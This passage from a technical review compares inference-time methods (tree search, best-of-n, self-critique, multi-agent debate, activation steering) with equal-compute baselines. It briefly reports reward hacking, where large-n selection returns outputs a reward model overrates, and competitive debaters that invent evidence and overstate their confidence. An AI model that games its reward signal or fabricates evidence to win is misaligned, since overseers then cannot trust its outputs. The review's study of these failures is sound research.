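| Best-of-128 with the DPO-based score, no tree | 60.1% | 56.9% | 58.3% | 54.9% |
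| Tree search with the DPO-based score (TreeBoN) | 63.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 58.2% |

When both methods used the ordinary reward model, TreeBoN's tree search did no better than best-of-128, within the margin of error. Scoring with a DPO model instead, without the tree, gave an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 61.3% for the full method. Changing the scorer alone therefore achieved about two thirds of TreeBoN's lead, or about 60% with the other DPO model.

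Qiu and colleagues conclude that TreeBoN needs both parts for sustained improvements, which fits these averages. But TreeBoN also uses a preference-trained model that the baseline lacks. A developer who had that model could let it write the answers and apply best-of-n, but the GPT-4 comparisons do not include this baseline. They do include beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations, with the stronger DPO model. TreeBoN won 55% and 58% of those comparisons at the two lengths tested. Beam search is a weak baseline for open-ended writing, though, because the most probable text is often dull and repetitive.

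TreeBoN's saving in computation also comes partly from a baseline that wasted most of its samples. With only 8 candidates, TreeBoN won 54.5% of comparisons with best-of-128 while using about a sixteenth of the computation, but it won only 56.4% against best-of-8. These win rates are so close that GPT-4, the judge, can hardly have found best-of-128 much better than best-of-8, although the reward model would have preferred the best-of-128 response 94% of the time. Best-of-n with a smaller n might therefore have done just as well as best-of-128.

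The formula for TreeBoN's compute also contains an error. It includes running the DPO model but omits the reward model's final pass over the finished answers. Including that pass would raise TreeBoN's compute by up to half, which is too little to overturn the results.

### Tree search with a process reward model

Process reward models should suit tree search better because they are trained to score individual steps. Qiu and colleagues tested one on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with the two DPO models now generating the answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 128 candidates.

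| Model writing the answers | Token limit | Best-of-128 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DPO model | 192 | 43.7 | 51.0 |
| Second DPO model | 192 | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| First DPO model | 384 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Second DPO model | 384 | 91.3 | 90.0 |

With a 384-token limit, best-of-n scored slightly higher than tree search with both models, and did so again when the team repeated the test with 32 candidates, but the differences were within the noise. Tree search clearly helped only one model, and only at the shorter limit. That limit evidently cut off many solutions before they reached an answer. Doubling it raised the first model's score by more than 50 points, while tree search raised it by seven.

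Qiu and colleagues reported a nine-point gain for TreeBoN without the process reward model, on the same problems at a limit of 576 tokens. At 768 tokens, TreeBoN was two points ahead with one DPO model and two points behind with the other. Each run used 100 questions, so the nine-point gain is best read as the high end of a noisy range.

### CARDS and Speculative Rejection at equal token counts

Qiu and colleagues also compared the two rival methods, CARDS and Speculative Rejection, with best-of-16 while generating nearly the same number of tokens. CARDS won 51.0% of comparisons at a limit of 192 tokens and 49.7% at 384. Speculative Rejection won 49.7% and 48.8% at the same limits. Both methods tied with best-of-16, although they were run with the settings from their original papers and not tuned for the new models.

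The result for Speculative Rejection was almost inevitable. Abandoning 30% of its outputs halfway saved 15% of the tokens, so it could start 19 outputs instead of 16 for the same number of tokens. Even if it never dropped the output with the highest final reward and the reward model were the judge, best-of-19 would beat best-of-16 only 19/35 of the time, or 54.3%. The difference would be smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, and a test with a standard error of 2.9 points could easily miss it. A saving that small cannot produce a large gain in quality, though early rejection may still be worth using to reduce computation.

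### Gradient guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blank tokens and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) studies a form of guidance designed for these models. At each step, the program roughly guesses the remaining blanks and scores the completed text with a reward model. It then calculates which changes would raise the score and shifts the token probabilities in that direction. Standard guidance repeats this for every token, while the paper's faster version, FastGuide, reuses one calculation for up to eight tokens.

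The baseline was best-of-4. The guided methods also produced four outputs per prompt, and the main measure was the highest reward score among the four. Across two models and three sets of prompts, standard guidance scored 0.6 to 1.0 points above best-of-4 but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long.

In that time, best-of-n could have drawn between 14 and 18 outputs. The main results include no such baseline. As a rough estimate, if the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, going from 4 draws to 16 raises the expected best score by 0.74 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, that increase would match even the largest gain from guidance.

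Thaker and colleagues used the same reward model to guide decoding and to score the answers, so they added a separate 72-billion-parameter judge model that rated answers from 1 to 5. By its ratings, standard guidance beat best-of-4 by only 0.03 to 0.09 points.

FastGuide is a better-matched test because it took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long as best-of-4. The reward model scored it higher than best-of-4 in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.65 points. The outside judge scored it higher in two, lower in three and the same in one, with no gap above 0.05. Thaker and colleagues cite the judge's high ratings as a guard against reward hacking, and quality did not fall, but these ratings give no reason to prefer FastGuide to best-of-4. FastGuide does improve on standard guidance, which was its purpose.

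### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Mathematicians have studied the narrower question of whether it is best to return the highest-scoring of n outputs when the reward model is imperfect. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general it is not. Sriraman and Block (2026) proved that it is, up to a logarithmic factor, if n is well chosen. The two theorems can both be true because they define success differently.

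Huang and colleagues assume that every output has a true numerical reward, which the reward model estimates with a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on the language model's ordinary outputs. They compare best-of-n with an ideal way of answering. A number called coverage, $C$, measures how heavily that ideal relies on outputs the language model rarely writes. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the scale of the rewards, the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most about

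$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

As n grows, $C/n$ shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent output, but $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ grows because the pool is also more likely to contain an output that the reward model overrates. The best n is about $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which leaves a shortfall of about $C^{1/3}\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and that best-of-n cannot always reach this limit, whatever n is. If $C$ is close to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the limit is roughly 0.001 and the corresponding figure for best-of-n is roughly 0.01, so the difference can be large when the reward model is accurate.

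A very large n is dangerous because it makes best-of-n more likely to find a bad output that the reward model overrates. Suppose one output in a thousand is bad but scores higher than any good output. Best-of-16 would return a bad output 1.6% of the time, best-of-128 12% of the time, and best-of-8,192 almost always.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, does not always return the top-scoring output. It picks at random among the outputs that score above a threshold, with probabilities proportional to their distance above it. The setting $\beta$ controls how cautious the method is. With four outputs that score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and $\beta = 1$, the threshold is 1.67, and the chances of returning them are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the method always returns the top output, as best-of-4 does. For a fixed $\beta$, the method's guarantee does not get worse as n grows, and with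 the right $\beta$ it reaches the theoretical limit.

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, and the reward model's error by how often it misranks a pair of ordinary outputs. Under these definitions, they find that tuned best-of-n has nearly the best guarantee any method can have. The cases Huang and colleagues used to show best-of-n failing involve rare outputs with very high true rewards. Missing them greatly reduces the average reward but hardly affects the win rate, since an answer that is far better than its competitor counts as one win, just as a slightly better answer does.

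Which theorem matters depends on the application. Win rate is a natural choice for a chat assistant whose developers have only pairwise preferences. It is a poor measure of rare, serious harm, because a dangerous answer counts no more than a clumsy one. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, those answers can lower the win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A measure that accounts for how bad an answer is seems more appropriate for such harm, even if the numbers are hard to obtain.

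Both papers describe best-of-n as prone to reward hacking when n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose drawing many outputs and returning a random one from the highest-scoring fraction, a simpler remedy than InferenceTimePessimism. Choosing from the top tenth gives a win rate of about 95% by the reward model's own scores, the same as best-of-19, and drawing more outputs does not make the selection more extreme. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than this rule when win rate is the goal. Even so, they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice wherever developers can tune n.

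### What the earlier experiments found

Sriraman and Block report that tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed InferenceTimePessimism, its complicated replacement. This can't be confirmed from Huang and colleagues' published tables, which include best-of-n only at a fixed n of 8,192, not a tuned one. The tables compare it with InferenceTimePessimism at a chosen $\beta$ (the best one, in the main table).

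The tables contain 44 comparisons across four language models, four reward models and up to three sets of mathematics and science questions. The totals below show how often each method had the higher accuracy, with the reward models listed from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism ahead | Best-of-8,192 ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| GEMMA-RM | 10 | 1 | 0 |
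| LLAMA-RM | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| ARMO-RM | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 15 | 1 |

Many of these gaps are within the margin of error, but which method led tended to depend on the reward model. InferenceTimePessimism led in almost every comparison with the two smaller reward models, while best-of-n led in most comparisons with the two larger ones, even with an untuned n. On GSM8K with Mistral-7B, using OASST to select from 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by a relative 12% compared with single answers. Using ARMO-RM raised it by 64%, compared with 53% for InferenceTimePessimism.

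Huang and colleagues say in their appendix that the performance of best-of-n with a properly tuned n was "similar" to that of their own method. They plot accuracy against n but do not tabulate the best point on each curve. "Similar" is a fair summary of what they report. Sriraman and Block write "mostly outperformed", which is stronger than Huang and colleagues' tables can support, and give no count to back it up.

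These experiments also do little to settle the main theoretical dispute. Every question in the tables had a right or wrong answer, and Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that tuned best-of-n will be close to optimal in that case. Their one open-ended test used 128 prompts and was too noisy to distinguish the methods. The paper therefore barely tests finely graded rewards, the case in which they proved best-of-n inferior.

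### Choosing n

Tuning n takes relatively little compute, because one pool of outputs can be reused for every value. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per question, then repeatedly drew random subsets of each size and recorded how often the top-scoring answer was correct. A smaller project could generate 128 outputs for each held-out prompt, draw subsets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and have an outside judge rate the top-scoring output from each subset. The best n is where the judge's ratings peak, or where they stop improving enough to justify the extra compute.

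Researchers should tune n separately for each reward model and type of task. In Huang and colleagues' formula, halving the reward model's error raises the best n by a factor of about 1.6. With InferenceTimePessimism, researchers usually have to tune $\beta$ instead to prevent reward hacking entirely.

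## Do self-critique and debate beat drawing more samples?

Self-critique and debate need no reward model. The language model reads its own answers, or answers from other copies of itself, and tries to improve on them. This generates several times as much text as a single answer. The simplest way to use that extra text is self-consistency, which samples more answers and picks the most common one.

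On questions with a checkable answer, self-consistency has matched or beaten self-critique and debate in most comparisons at equal compute. The main exceptions involve debate between different models. Critique and debate look better in safety experiments, but those experiments lack some of the baselines needed to explain the gains.

### What the methods do and how many calls they make

Self-Refine, a form of self-critique, uses one model call for the first answer and two more for each round of criticism and rewriting. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) uses three rounds, for a total of seven calls.

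In Reflexion, the model answers and then labels its answer correct or incorrect. If the label is "correct", the procedure stops. Otherwise, the model writes a short reflection on what may have gone wrong and tries again with its reflections in the prompt. Each retry takes three calls (verdict, reflection and new answer), so the first answer plus three retries takes ten.

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and revises its own, and after a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote usually decides the final answer. Three copies that each revise twice make nine model calls. Some researchers count the initial answers as a round, so "two rounds" with three copies can mean six calls or nine.

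Self-verified best-of-n takes nine calls when n is eight: eight to write the answers and one to pick the best.

Generated tokens are a better measure of compute than model calls, but they leave out input tokens. Debate uses many input tokens because each copy of the model needs the other copies' full answers for every update.

### Early tests at equal cost

The original debate experiment compared three debaters with a majority vote over three answers, but three debaters who each update twice write nine answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, using GPT-3.5 and the original prompts. (This is a different team from the one that proposed InferenceTimePessimism.) This time, the majority vote, also called self-consistency, was given as many answers as the debaters wrote.

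| Answers per question | Self-consistency | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate scored slightly higher than a vote over three answers. But when both methods used nine answers, debate scored 5.2 points lower than self-consistency, a gap too large to attribute to chance with this many questions. The debaters' second update did not raise debate's score, while three more independent answers raised self-consistency's by almost three points.

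Huang and colleagues also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to its prompts. The task was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, and answers were scored by how many of them appeared. The first prompt did not clearly require all the concepts, but the feedback prompt told the model to look for missing ones. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, first answers scored 53.0%, and corrected answers, which took seven calls, scored 61.1%. The team then changed the first prompt to tell the model to include every concept. First answers, which took one call, rose to 81.8%, more than 20 points above the earlier seven-call result. Self-correction lowered that score to 75.1%.

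Their tests without an answer key measured a problem that Kamoi and colleagues later described in their survey. When the key was used to decide when to stop revising, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing could produce most of that gain. A program that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the remaining options, and guessed once more if that was also wrong, would fix half the errors and score 87.9%. Without the key, one round of self-correction cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 38.1%, while two rounds on GSM8K cut it only from 75.9% to 74.7%.

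Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, extended the comparison to seven strategies, six datasets and five models, including GPT-4. They counted both input and output tokens and gave every strategy the same cap. Self-consistency frequently won. But they used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates from the variation in a later experiment that a 95% interval for the difference between two methods would have been about ±3 to ±8 points, wide enough to cover many of the differences in question.

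### Five debate methods on nine benchmarks

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of debate. It compared five methods on four models and nine benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It used the developers' own code where possible and gave each method about six calls.

The simplest method, Society of Minds, uses identical debaters. Exchange-of-Thoughts gives its debaters personalities and tells each one how confident the others are. In ChatEval, agents playing a member of the public, a critic and a scientist speak in turn. Multi-Persona has one agent propose an answer, another disagree with it and a third act as judge. AgentVerse gives its agents expert roles suited to the question, and for programming tasks it also runs the code.

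Debate usually beat a prompt that contained only the question, as its developers had claimed. On GPT-4o-mini, it did so in 34 of 45 tests by the team's count, or 32 by the averages in their table. Chain-of-thought prompting was much harder to beat, although it needs only one call and the instruction "Let's think step by step". Each debate method was significantly better than chain-of-thought prompting in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and Multi-Persona was in none. Adding debaters or rounds rarely changed the outcome.

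That comparison is a little unfair to debate because Society of Minds and ChatEval did not tell their debaters to reason step by step, whereas the baseline prompt did. When Zhang and colleagues added the instruction to Society of Minds on GPT-4o-mini, the number of benchmarks on which it beat chain-of-thought prompting rose from two to eight out of nine. Most of those leads were small, and debate used several times as many model calls.

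Self-consistency is the more relevant baseline because it also uses several calls. The improved Society of Minds beat it by 2.0 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and by 1.4 on competition mathematics, but trailed it by about a point or less on the other five benchmarks where voting was possible. With comparable prompts, debate and voting performed about equally on this model.

### Measuring every method against a cost curve

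A shared token cap doesn't ensure a fair comparison, since some methods may use less of it than others. Mirzaei, at Stony Brook University, instead counted the tokens each method generated and compared it with self-consistency using exactly that many tokens. The experiment covered Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and used 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a collection of competition problems.

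The procedure requires only one pool of samples per model and benchmark:

1. Draw 16 independent step-by-step answers to each question, and record the length and final answer of each.
2. To estimate self-consistency with n answers, pick n at random from the pool, take the majority vote and add up their tokens. Repeat this 200 times for each of eight values of n between 1 and 16.
3. Plot average accuracy against average tokens to get the cost curve.
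4. Find the two points on either side of the method's own cost and draw a straight line between them.

If a method costs $c$ tokens, and self-consistency with $m$ and $n$ answers costs $c_m$ and $c_n$ and scores $A_m$ and $A_n$, the score to beat is

$$A(c) = A_m + \frac{c - c_m}{c_n - c_m}\,(A_n - A_m)$$

This target is realistic, because a developer could reach it by drawing $m$ answers for some questions and $n$ for the others. It also slightly favors the method under test, because accuracy rises quickly and then levels off, which puts the straight line a little below the true curve.

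On MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine scored 66.7%, 6.3 points below self-consistency at the same number of generated tokens (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 11.1). Self-Refine generated 2,627 tokens per question. One sampled answer averaged 536 tokens, so four take about 2,145 and six about 3,217. Self-Refine's total is 45% of the way between these, and interpolating self-consistency's accuracy to that point gives 73.0%.

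A single answer at temperature 0 also scored 66.7% and used only 543 tokens, while Self-Refine used nearly five times as many. Self-Refine's score was identical to that of the single answer in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and lower in the other. The rewrites either seldom changed the final answer or broke as many answers as they fixed.

The table shows how many percentage points each multi-call method scored above or below self-consistency at equal cost. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after Mirzaei corrected for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark.

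| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion, retries forced | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Self-verified best-of-8 | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | not run | not run |
| Reflexion as published | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | not run | not run |

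With two single-call methods included, there were 36 comparisons. None was significantly better than self-consistency, ten were significantly worse, and the other 26 could have gone either way. A stricter correction across all 36 leaves two significant losses. (Parts of the paper's text still refer to 28 comparisons and six losses, which evidently predate most of the 7B results.)

Reflexion's small gains on the 1.5B model are misleading because the model marked its first answer correct on every question, so it never reflected or retried. Mirzaei added a version that always retries three times, and it fell below the curve everywhere. On the 3B model, the published version stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions. If a paper reported only accuracy, readers might credit reflection for scores it didn't affect.

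### Judging compared with counting

Self-verified best-of-8 allows an even cleaner test. The model's choice can be compared with a majority vote over the same eight answers, so only the final selection step differs.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Majority vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
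| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

The smaller models were poor judges. The 1.5B model picked the first answer about three quarters of the time, which is little better than plain sampling. On MATH-500, the 3B model's choices were right 52.0% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a single sampled answer.

The 7B model nearly closed the gap with majority voting, mainly because it chose the majority answer more often. It disagreed with the vote on 8 of 150 GSM8K questions, compared with 30 for the 1.5B model. When they disagreed and one of them was right, it was still usually the vote. Mirzaei sees no sign that judging will overtake voting as models grow, but the evidence at 7B is weak because the published percentages imply that only five GSM8K questions and six MATH-500 questions separated the two methods.

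The results also depend on how unfinished answers are graded. Each call was limited to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions, and the grader marked these wrong. This affects voting less because only some of the answers need to finish. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 MATH-500 questions on which every method and every sample from the 7B model gave a readable answer, self-verified best-of-8 moved from 2.4 points below the curve to 2.7 above it, a significant gain. Self-Refine's loss shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant. The remaining questions are easier than average, so this analysis isn't clearly better, but it weakens the claim that nothing beats self-consistency at 7B.

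Counting input tokens would favour voting even more, because self-verified best-of-8 has to reread all eight solutions. Including those tokens widened its deficit against voting from 14.1 points to 16.8 for the 3B model on MATH-500.

The experiment has other limits. With 150 questions, it could typically detect only differences of five or six points. Each method ran once, with one set of prompts and settings. Mirzaei argues that tuning these would have required the correct answers, but tuning on a separate set of questions would have avoided that problem. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. Self-Refine was also designed largely for open-ended writing, where a critique can improve an answer in many small ways, whereas a mathematical answer is either right or wrong.

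### Why copies of one model gain little from debate

Voting works best when answers are independent, because wrong answers then tend to differ from one another while correct ones match. Debate makes the answers less independent. *Debate or Vote* (Mirzaei, Choi and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under its assumptions, a round of debate leaves the debaters' average belief in the correct answer unchanged, so any gain would come from the final vote.

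In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested larger teams and found that discussion can do harm. Each team consisted of ten copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In some teams, the copies read one another's reasoning for two rounds after their first answers. In others, each copy revised its answer alone. All teams finished with a vote.

Debate scored lower for all three models on both benchmarks, by between 1.7 and 27.6 points, and used more than twice as many tokens. The gaps for Llama 3.1 8B were not significant. Agreement often rose as accuracy fell. On a harder version of GSM8K, an average of 84% of Qwen2.5-7B copies gave the same answer after debate, compared with 73% after solitary revision, but the debating teams were right less often. The teams were more accurate (63.2% against 58.8%) when the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of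 one another's reasoning.

This is good evidence against debate among identical small models, but weak evidence for self-correction. The main results don't include a vote over ten unrevised answers, so they can't show whether self-correction was worth the extra compute.

### Debate between different models

Different models have different knowledge and make different mistakes, so debate between them can help more than debate between copies of one model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by choosing GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random for each debater's turn. This raised Society of Minds to an average of 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, but GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0% with one chain-of-thought call per question. The mixed debate did beat the two models' average chain-of-thought score of 72.5%.

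The mixed team did better once its debaters also reasoned step by step. It then beat GPT-4o-mini's self-consistency on six of seven benchmarks, and by an average of 1.7 points across all seven. This is evidence for mixing models, but it doesn't show that debate is necessary. The natural baseline would be a majority vote over answers from both models, which the paper does not report.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) did include such a vote. Its main task was to detect errors in GPT-4's responses. It compared three kinds of debate between two models. Competitive debaters tried to win over a judge, consensus-seeking debaters tried to agree, and collaborative debaters gave the judge missing evidence and conceded good points. Collaborative debaters skipped the debate when their first verdicts agreed, while competitive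 debaters argued over every response.

Competitive debate did badly, and its debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence. It improved when the debaters also skipped the responses they agreed on, but it still scored below collaborative debate. Chen and colleagues explain the poor results with game theory. If debaters care only about winning, their arguments may carry no information about who is right. A perfectly rational judge would then gain nothing from listening, and a less rational one can end up worse off.

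Collaborative debate did better. The researchers measured detection with the F2 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged responses that really contain errors) and recall $R$ (the share of errors flagged), with more weight on recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1 70B, collaborative debate scored 2.1 or 2.6 points above the better single model, depending on which of the two judged. It also beat self-consistency at the same number of tokens, and it beat a vote between the two models even when the vote used 28 calls. When GPT-4o-mini debated a much weaker model, debate scored 1.5 points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

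This is the best evidence that the content of a debate can help more than a vote, but it is hard to interpret because the F2 score rewards a detector for flagging almost everything. If 60% of the responses contained errors, flagging every response would score 88%, while collaborative debate averaged about 83% in the repeated tests. The main tables do not include this trivial baseline. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, collaborative debate beat the better single model by only about 1.3 to 1.4 points in one run.

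The advantage also disappeared on GSM8K, where collaborative debate between two smaller models scored 90.6% with 16 calls and the better of the two scored 90.8% alone.

### When a second look helps

Self-correction should work best when checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks that included SAT puzzles, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. The team asked each model for an answer and then, in a second call, for a revision.

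Their baseline was the first answer alone, so their results do not show whether correction beats extra sampling. For a rough bound on extra sampling, suppose a model solves a share $p$ of puzzles at the first attempt and a perfect checker picks the better of two independent attempts. The success rate is then at most $1 - (1-p)^2$. Real resampling would do worse, because puzzles vary in difficulty and a model tends to fail the hard ones repeatedly.

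| Model | First answer | After self-correction | Upper limit for two checked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

Self-correction came close to this limit or exceeded it without an outside checker, which is impressive even if the second call may have used more tokens than the first. On SAT, the models also changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of puzzles, compared with up to 13% of questions on harder reasoning tests.

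The gains were smaller elsewhere. Stav and colleagues found that self-correction tended to help more where answers were easier to verify, across the 23 or so kinds of question in one reasoning benchmark. It made almost no difference or did harm on questions whose answers weren't easy to verify and didn't take much reasoning, such as recommending a film.

### Safety experiments

Harmful text may also be easier to recognise than to avoid. Despite their findings on reasoning, Huang and colleagues thought self-correction might work for style and safety, because models can often tell when a response is inappropriate.

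The most detailed safety test of debate is *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025). Three small models answered harmful requests, read one another's answers and responded again, for three rounds in total. In the best version, GPT-4o-mini joined and asked probing questions. LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, then labelled every answer. If it found any unsafe ones, another model wrote a lesson based on the debate, and a "memory" made those lessons available in later debates.

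The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests, for two groups of three models.

| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Self-revision without guidance | 32.9 | 37.0 |
| Debate, no memory | 21.0 | 28.9 |
| Self-critique with written principles | 15.4 | 8.3 |
| Debate, lessons added to the prompt | 15.2 | 6.4 |
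| Debate, lessons added to the prompt and used in training | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Debate, lessons turned into rules that block requests | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Debate clearly beat unguided revision, but self-critique with written safety principles beat debate without memory, by 20 points in the second group. On CoSafe, a set of indirect requests made in conversation, debate did better, leaving 4.5% and 5.8% of answers unsafe, compared with 8.1% and 11.2% for self-critique.

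Asad and colleagues compared self-critique and debate at nearly equal token totals. Self-critique used about a third fewer tokens per turn, so they gave it extra revisions. Debate still performed better, and extra revisions alone evidently can't close the gap. One model needed up to nine revisions to approach what debate achieved in three rounds, and others stopped improving or got worse.

The two methods also differed in more than token use. The debaters in this comparison appear to have had memory, since without it they did worse than self-critique on HarmBench. That memory held lessons from debates labelled by LlamaGuard, which also scored the final results. Self-critique had only its fixed principles, so giving it the same lessons would show how much the debate itself adds. The team checked LlamaGuard against human labels and reported that refusals of harmless questions stayed low with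 memory, so the improvement is probably real even if its cause is unclear.

Their comparison with "best-of-N" sampling is weaker. They drew three or five answers from each model in the second group but didn't select among them. The average share of unsafe answers was 42.8% with three samples and 42.7% with five, because drawing more answers doesn't change the average. They also reported that all five answers were unsafe 29.7% of the time, and called this an optimistic bound. But LlamaGuard was already part of the system and could have picked a safe answer whenever there was one, which would have given exactly 29.7% by its own labels. Debate without memory scored 28.9%, but that figure includes the first round, before the models had read anything, so the final answers may have been somewhat safer.

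Chen and colleagues report an even larger effect. With eight calls, collaborative debate between two small models let 0.3% of harmful requests succeed, compared with 15% and 32% for the models on their own. Consensus-seeking debate between the same two models let 23% succeed, so most of the gain came from the kind of debate. A single model with similar instructions might do just as well, but the main results do not include that baseline. They also do not show how often the debaters refused harmless requests.

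### Do the mathematics results carry over to alignment?

Social bias is a useful test case because self-consistency, the strongest baseline in mathematics, could make it worse. A majority vote strengthens whatever answer a model already favours. If a model gives the stereotyped answer to a question 60% of the time, a vote over nine samples will return it 73% of the time. A critique that mentions stereotypes could steer the model away from that answer, so self-critique could easily beat self-consistency on such questions even though it lost on MATH-500.

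Self-critique would still have to beat a better prompt. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested models on questions that invite stereotyped answers. An instruction in the original prompt to avoid bias was enough to reduce bias in the larger models, without having them revise a draft. For an alignment version of Mirzaei's cost curve, researchers would therefore start with a prompt that states the same principles as the critique, then use any remaining tokens to draw more samples and have a judge choose among them.

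## Does steering a model's activations beat instructing it in a prompt?

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it as it generates text, so the obvious baseline is a prompt that asks for the same behaviour. On AxBench, a large 2025 benchmark, prompting easily beat every steering method tested. Some newer methods score higher than AxBench's prompts, but their answers stray further from the question. Steering looks stronger on personality and emotion, but mostly in comparisons with short, untuned prompts.

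### Difference-in-means steering

The simplest steering vector is a difference between two averages. Researchers collect texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, run the model on both sets, and record its activations at one layer. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the two sets of recorded activations, the vector is

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

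During generation, the program scales $w$ to length 1 and adds a multiple of it to the activation $h$ at each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ has to be large enough to have an effect and small enough to leave the text readable. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the target trait became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance kept falling. Researchers therefore usually generate text at several strengths and keep the one that scores best, ideally on prompts they will not use for the final test.

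The vector captures every average difference between the two sets of texts, including accidental ones. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by drawing about 90% of its examples from one topic. The score of a simple vector built from averages fell by 46%, and the vector pointed largely towards the topic. The paper's own method removes directions in which examples of other concepts vary more than examples of the target, and its score fell by only 12%.

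Results also vary from one input to the next. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference-in-means vectors on 36 sets of two-option questions. The vectors worked on average, but they made the desired answer less likely on about a third of questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), changing only where the activations came from substantially changed how often steering worked, so a poor result for difference in means can reflect a poorly built vector.

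### Steering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Each direction, called a feature, ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as baseball. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. It needs no labels, so the features must be interpreted afterwards, usually by another language model that reads texts that activate them.

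A developer who wants more baseball can then find the baseball feature and add its direction to the activations, using the same formula as before. The alternative is to hold the feature at a fixed level. If its current level is $z_f$ and its direction is $d_f$, this amounts to

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

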